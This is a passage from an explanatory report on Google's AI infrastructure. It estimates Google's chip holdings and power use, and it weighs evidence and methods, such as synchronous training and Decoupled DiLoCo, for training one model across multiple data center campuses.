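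Google doesn't disclose how many chips it has, so Epoch estimates the number. For TPUs, it starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and divides by estimates of the price per chip. It then counts all the TPUs as Google's. For Nvidia chips, it uses analysts' estimates and Nvidia's statements about its largest customers to estimate Google's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, which it puts at about 8% through 2024 and 9% in 2025. The final figure is the median of many simulations that vary the uncertain inputs.

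Epoch AI counts a chip when the supplier records the sale. A chip can take weeks or months after delivery to start working in a data center, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*, so some of the 5 million H100-equivalents were probably not running yet at the end of 2025.

The power they need depends on the mix of older and newer chips. Epoch's estimate for eastern Council Bluffs works out at 700 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and its estimate for Omaha, where it assumes older chips, at 1,190 watts. Both include the rest of the server and the network. Across 5 million H100-equivalents, they give:

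At 700 watts: 3.5 GW of IT power, or 4.2 GW of facility power

At 1,190 watts: 6.0 GW of IT power, or 7.1 GW of facility power

Electricity use makes the lower figure of 4.2 GW more believable. At 60 to 80% use, 7.1 GW of AI capacity would draw 4.3 to 5.7 GW on average. Google's data centers were drawing about 5.7 GW in total by the end of 2025, so this would leave at most 1.4 GW for everything else. But S&P Global's figures imply that they drew a little under 2.4 GW in 2022, before most of the growth in AI, and the electricity use of Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud computing is unlikely to have fallen that much. With 4.2 GW of AI capacity, 2.3 to 3.2 GW would be left for them, which fits the 2022 figure much better.

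TPU production will become a worse guide to Google's own capacity in 2026, because Google now sells TPUs as well as using them. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, already rents computing from Google, and Epoch wrote that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. The TPUs Anthropic rents in Google's data centers count toward Google's power use, but those a customer buys and installs in another company's building do not, even though both add to Broadcom's revenue in the same way.

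Google confirmed in June that it was supplying TPUs to some customers for their own data centers. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were a "meaningful contributor" to revenue growth at Google's cloud business by the third quarter. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company didn't explain why, but TPU systems waiting for delivery could be part of the increase. Epoch has said it will reconsider attributing every TPU to Google.

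Not all the chips in Google's own buildings are available for Gemini. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that Google rents out much of its computing or uses it for other products, and that estimates for Google DeepMind are especially uncertain. The TPUs Anthropic rents could fill several buildings on a campus that Epoch lists as possibly serving DeepMind.

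## Evidence that several campuses train one model

Whether Google's campuses work on a single training run depends on the company's software and networks. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Google.

### What Google has disclosed

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPU v4 chips in multiple data centers, with the chips grouped in pods of 4,096. Training was synchronous, meaning all copies of the model combined their updates before any copy took the next step. The run's goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, was 97%, up from 85% with Google's earlier methods.

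In December 2023, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run spanned "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". By his account, the "multiple data centers" were not just several buildings on one campus. He said that using several sites let training continue if one had power trouble, and let Google use more machines than one site had the space and power for. He wouldn't say how many sites there were.

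In February 2025, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* that Google's largest runs used many pods in "multiple metro areas" and were still fully synchronous. He thought Google had already reported this for Gemini 1.5. His statement implies longer links than SemiAnalysis described within either region. Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are all in one metro area, as are the three Ohio campuses, and Lincoln wasn't running yet. If Google used the Omaha-area campuses for one of these runs, it must have linked them to somewhere farther away, such as Columbus.

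The Gemini Team again used synchronous training for Gemini 2.5, on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, but about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks while the team debugged the model, so this isn't quite the same measure as the 97% for Gemini Ultra. Without those steps, the figure is about 89% (0.934 × 0.955).

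*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) says that TPUs can train giant models across pods "in multiple regions" with a goodput above 90%. It cites the Gemini 2.5 report, which mentions only data centers, not regions. Google Cloud treats Iowa and Columbus as separate regions, so if the paper uses the word in that sense, the pods were probably hundreds of kilometers apart. The paper doesn't describe a training run on Ironwood.

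Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, came closest to SemiAnalysis's account. They wrote that Google distributes AI workloads across campuses to overcome the power limits of any single site. But "workloads" could include answering users' questions or running a separate job at each campus.

None of these Google employees named a campus or said how much power a run used.

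### How pods at different sites train together

Each step of a synchronous run across several sites works roughly like this:

1. Every pod starts with an identical copy of the model, spread across many chips.
2. Each pod processes a different batch of training data and calculates how the model's parameters should change.
3. The chips in a pod combine their results over the pod's own fast network.
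4. The pods exchange and average these results over the data center network, and over long-distance fiber if they are at different sites.
5. Every pod applies the same averaged update, and the next step begins.

*Gemma* (2024) gives a more detailed example from Google's Gemma family of smaller open models. Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 pods of 256 TPU v5e chips. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, and each copy occupied 16 chips. The system combined updates from all 256 copies, first within each pod and then between pods.

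This arrangement suits distant campuses because the heaviest traffic, between chips that share one copy of the model, stays within a pod. The campuses can also differ in size. Patel and colleagues gave the example of one campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000. The smaller campus would process about 75% as much data per step, and its updates would get proportionately less weight in the average.

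Google coordinates its runs with Pathways, a system that lets one Python program control every chip. A compiler called MegaScale XLA schedules the exchanges between pods so that they overlap with computing as much as possible. Patel and colleagues wrote that MegaScaler, presumably the same software, can divide a synchronous run among the pods on a campus and among the campuses in a region. This is the most direct public claim that Google trains across neighboring campuses, but they didn't give a source or name a run that had worked this way.

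The main drawback of synchronous training is that every copy has to wait for the slowest one. If one chip is 10% slower than the rest, the whole run is 10% slower. Patel and colleagues cited a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which the chips fell from 40% to 30% of their theoretical speed as more of them slowed down. Performance recovered after engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run.

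Failures can be worse than slow chips, because in a basic setup one broken chip sends the whole run back to its last saved checkpoint. For Gemini Ultra, Google avoided this by recovering from an intact copy of the model in another part of the cluster. With Gemini 2.5, the system dropped the affected group of chips and kept training at about 97% of full speed until those chips recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the old approach.

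Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong answers. The Gemini Team handled this by immediately repeating any step with suspicious results. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error.

### Distance and bandwidth

Light travels through fiber at about 208,188 kilometers per second, according to Patel and colleagues. The table gives the minimum time for a signal to travel to another site and back. The last column compares this time with a 3-second training step because Dean said a step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds.

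| Link | Distance | Round trip | Share of a 3-second step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between the Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion campuses | 15 miles (24 km) | 0.2 ms | 0.01% |
| From those campuses to Lincoln | 50 miles (80 km) | 0.8 ms | 0.03% |
| Columbus to Omaha | 1,100 km | 10.6 ms | 0.35% |
| US east coast to west coast | 4,500 km | 43.2 ms | 1.4% |

Real delays are longer because fiber doesn't run in a straight line and network equipment adds some time. Even so, distance is a negligible problem within either region and a small one between them.

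Patel and colleagues were more worried about distance. They wrote that a coast-to-coast delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training, and that delay would eventually matter more than bandwidth. Dean said that 50 ms doesn't matter much when a step takes seconds, and Noam Shazeer, another senior Google researcher, added that only bandwidth matters. The arithmetic supports Dean and Shazeer if the sites exchange updates only once or twice per step.

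To see how much bandwidth might be necessary, Patel and colleagues imagined a model with 100 trillion parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 400 terabytes, or 3.2 petabits (Pbit). They assumed links of 5 Pbit per second between campuses in a region and 1 Pbit per second between regions:

Within a region: 3.2 Pbit / 5 Pbit per second = 0.64 seconds

Between regions: 3.2 Pbit / 1 Pbit per second = 3.2 seconds

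The model size and link speeds are assumptions, not measurements of Google's network. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, 3.2 seconds would roughly double the length of a 3-second step. A smaller model's update would take much less time to send. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, and sending an update for all of them at 2 bytes each would take 0.03 seconds at 1 Pbit per second.

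The fiber itself is unlikely to be an obstacle in Iowa and Nebraska. Patel and colleagues estimate that one fiber pair can carry up to 25.5 terabits per second with fairly simple equipment, so 5 petabits per second would take about 200 pairs. Companies often lay thousands of pairs between nearby data centers, because digging the trench costs far more than the fiber.

Google hasn't said how much bandwidth connects its campuses. Koley and Singh gave 47 Pbit per second for Virgo, a network that can connect 134,000 of Google's eighth-generation TPU 8t chips and extend across several data centers. That is the capacity between two halves of the network, wherever the chips are, so it can't be used as the speed of a link between Omaha and Council Bluffs.

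Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests the idea at a much larger scale, with a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites at 6 Pbit per second. The analysts calculated that, for a model with 72 trillion parameters, each exchange between sites would take about 0.22 seconds and each training step about 5 seconds. Even if computing and communication did not overlap, the exchanges would add less than 5 days to a 100-day run.

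They estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. They also noted that Nvidia had tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart, nearly the distance from Columbus to Omaha.

### Synchronizing less often

Patel and colleagues expected AI companies to move away from synchronous training. They thought this might be awkward for Google, which had built MegaScaler around synchronous training and, as of September 2024, used Pathways only for synchronous runs in production. But Google DeepMind researchers were already working on an alternative called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication).

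In the original version, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

Average change = sum of (parameters H steps ago − parameters now) over all sites / number of sites

A second, "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. The outer optimizer also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which produces better models than averaging the copies alone.

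Communicating once every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange still happens in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The sites can keep training while a fragment is in transit, but they still have to train in lockstep, so a slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed that constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their method lets each group of chips train at its own pace and send fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program can update the shared model after receiving fragments from a single group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If one group fails, the others keep training,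 and the failed group catches up when it returns.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes the largest test across distant sites, in which a team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The paper reports that training used 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth and was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training.

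Gemma 4 models trained with the new method scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, averaging 64.1% compared with 64.4% for standard training. Douillard and colleagues compared the two methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters and found similar results at each size. These models are much smaller than Llama 4 Behemoth, so the results don't show that the method would preserve quality in the largest training runs.

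Decoupled DiLoCo would also help Google combine campuses with different generations of TPUs. In one experiment, the slowest groups of chips ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% variation in speed. Goodput was 84% when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when they didn't, and the resulting models were about equally good.

If Google adopts this method for its largest models, fiber will become a poor clue to which campuses train together. If bandwidth needs grow in proportion to model size, the 100-trillion-parameter model that Patel and colleagues imagined would need about 17 to 42 terabits per second, which one or two fiber pairs could carry. Douillard called the method practical for production-level training but didn't report that Google had trained a Gemini model with it.

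### The step up to a gigawatt

The Gemini 2.5 training run probably used much less than a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated that it used 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 MW of facility power, with a central estimate of 40 MW. To get these figures, Epoch guessed how much total computing the model needed, then assumed that the run lasted 100 days and used 30% of the chips' peak speed.

They may have set that peak too high. They used 918 trillion operations per second for a TPU v5p, while Jouppi and colleagues list 459 trillion for both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Using the lower speed would double the estimate to 40–400 MW.

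Epoch AI also suspected that the pods were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all in New Albany. That now looks less likely, because Dean mentioned multiple metro areas and Jouppi and colleagues later referred to multiple regions. Google seems to have spread its training runs over long distances even when they might have fit on one campus.

Epoch's assumptions imply about 7 MW of IT power per v5p pod, so a gigawatt would power about 140 pods. An Ironwood pod has about 1.8 times the rated power, so a gigawatt would power about 78 of them, or 720,000 chips.

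Hardware failures are another clue to the size of the Gemini 2.5 run. If each chip caused one interruption a year, a v5p pod would have about one an hour, and a gigawatt of them would have about 140 an hour. The Gemini Team reported interruptions "multiple times per hour", which sounds more like a handful of pods. (The rate of one a year is what Douillard and colleagues assumed in their simulations, where they called it aggressive. If real chips fail less often, the run could have been larger.)

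In the simulations, a synchronous run on 600,000 chips at that failure rate would have a goodput of 69%, even if it could drop failed chips and continue. Splitting the chips into eight decoupled groups would raise goodput to 94%. Google would therefore have a reason to use something like Decoupled DiLoCo for a gigawatt run even if bandwidth were unlimited.

Koley and Singh wrote that Google's system can scale to a million TPU 8t chips in one logical cluster. If each chip needs as much power as an Ironwood chip, the cluster would need about 1.4 GW of IT power. That is several times the capacity of any single campus in Epoch's data for the two regions, so the cluster would have to span campuses. However, Koley and Singh didn't report a training run of that size.

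Epoch AI expected most developers to build single campuses of several gigawatts before resorting to distributed training, because one campus is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. Google has less choice because its campuses in the two regions are much smaller than that. SemiAnalysis expected Google to be capable of gigawatt-scale runs at the end of 2025, when the newer buildings in both regions had about 1.2 GW of IT power combined. Without older buildings or other campuses, Google would have needed to link the two regions and use about 80% of that capacity for a gigawatt run.

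Google could settle whether several campuses train one model by publishing the number of pods in a run and their locations. Utilities might also be able to detect a shared run, because chips that train synchronously tend to compute and pause together, and in large clusters this can cause power use to swing by hundreds of megawatts. If power use at the Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs campuses repeatedly rose and fell together, or dropped at the same moment when a run stopped, that would be strong evidence that they were training one model.
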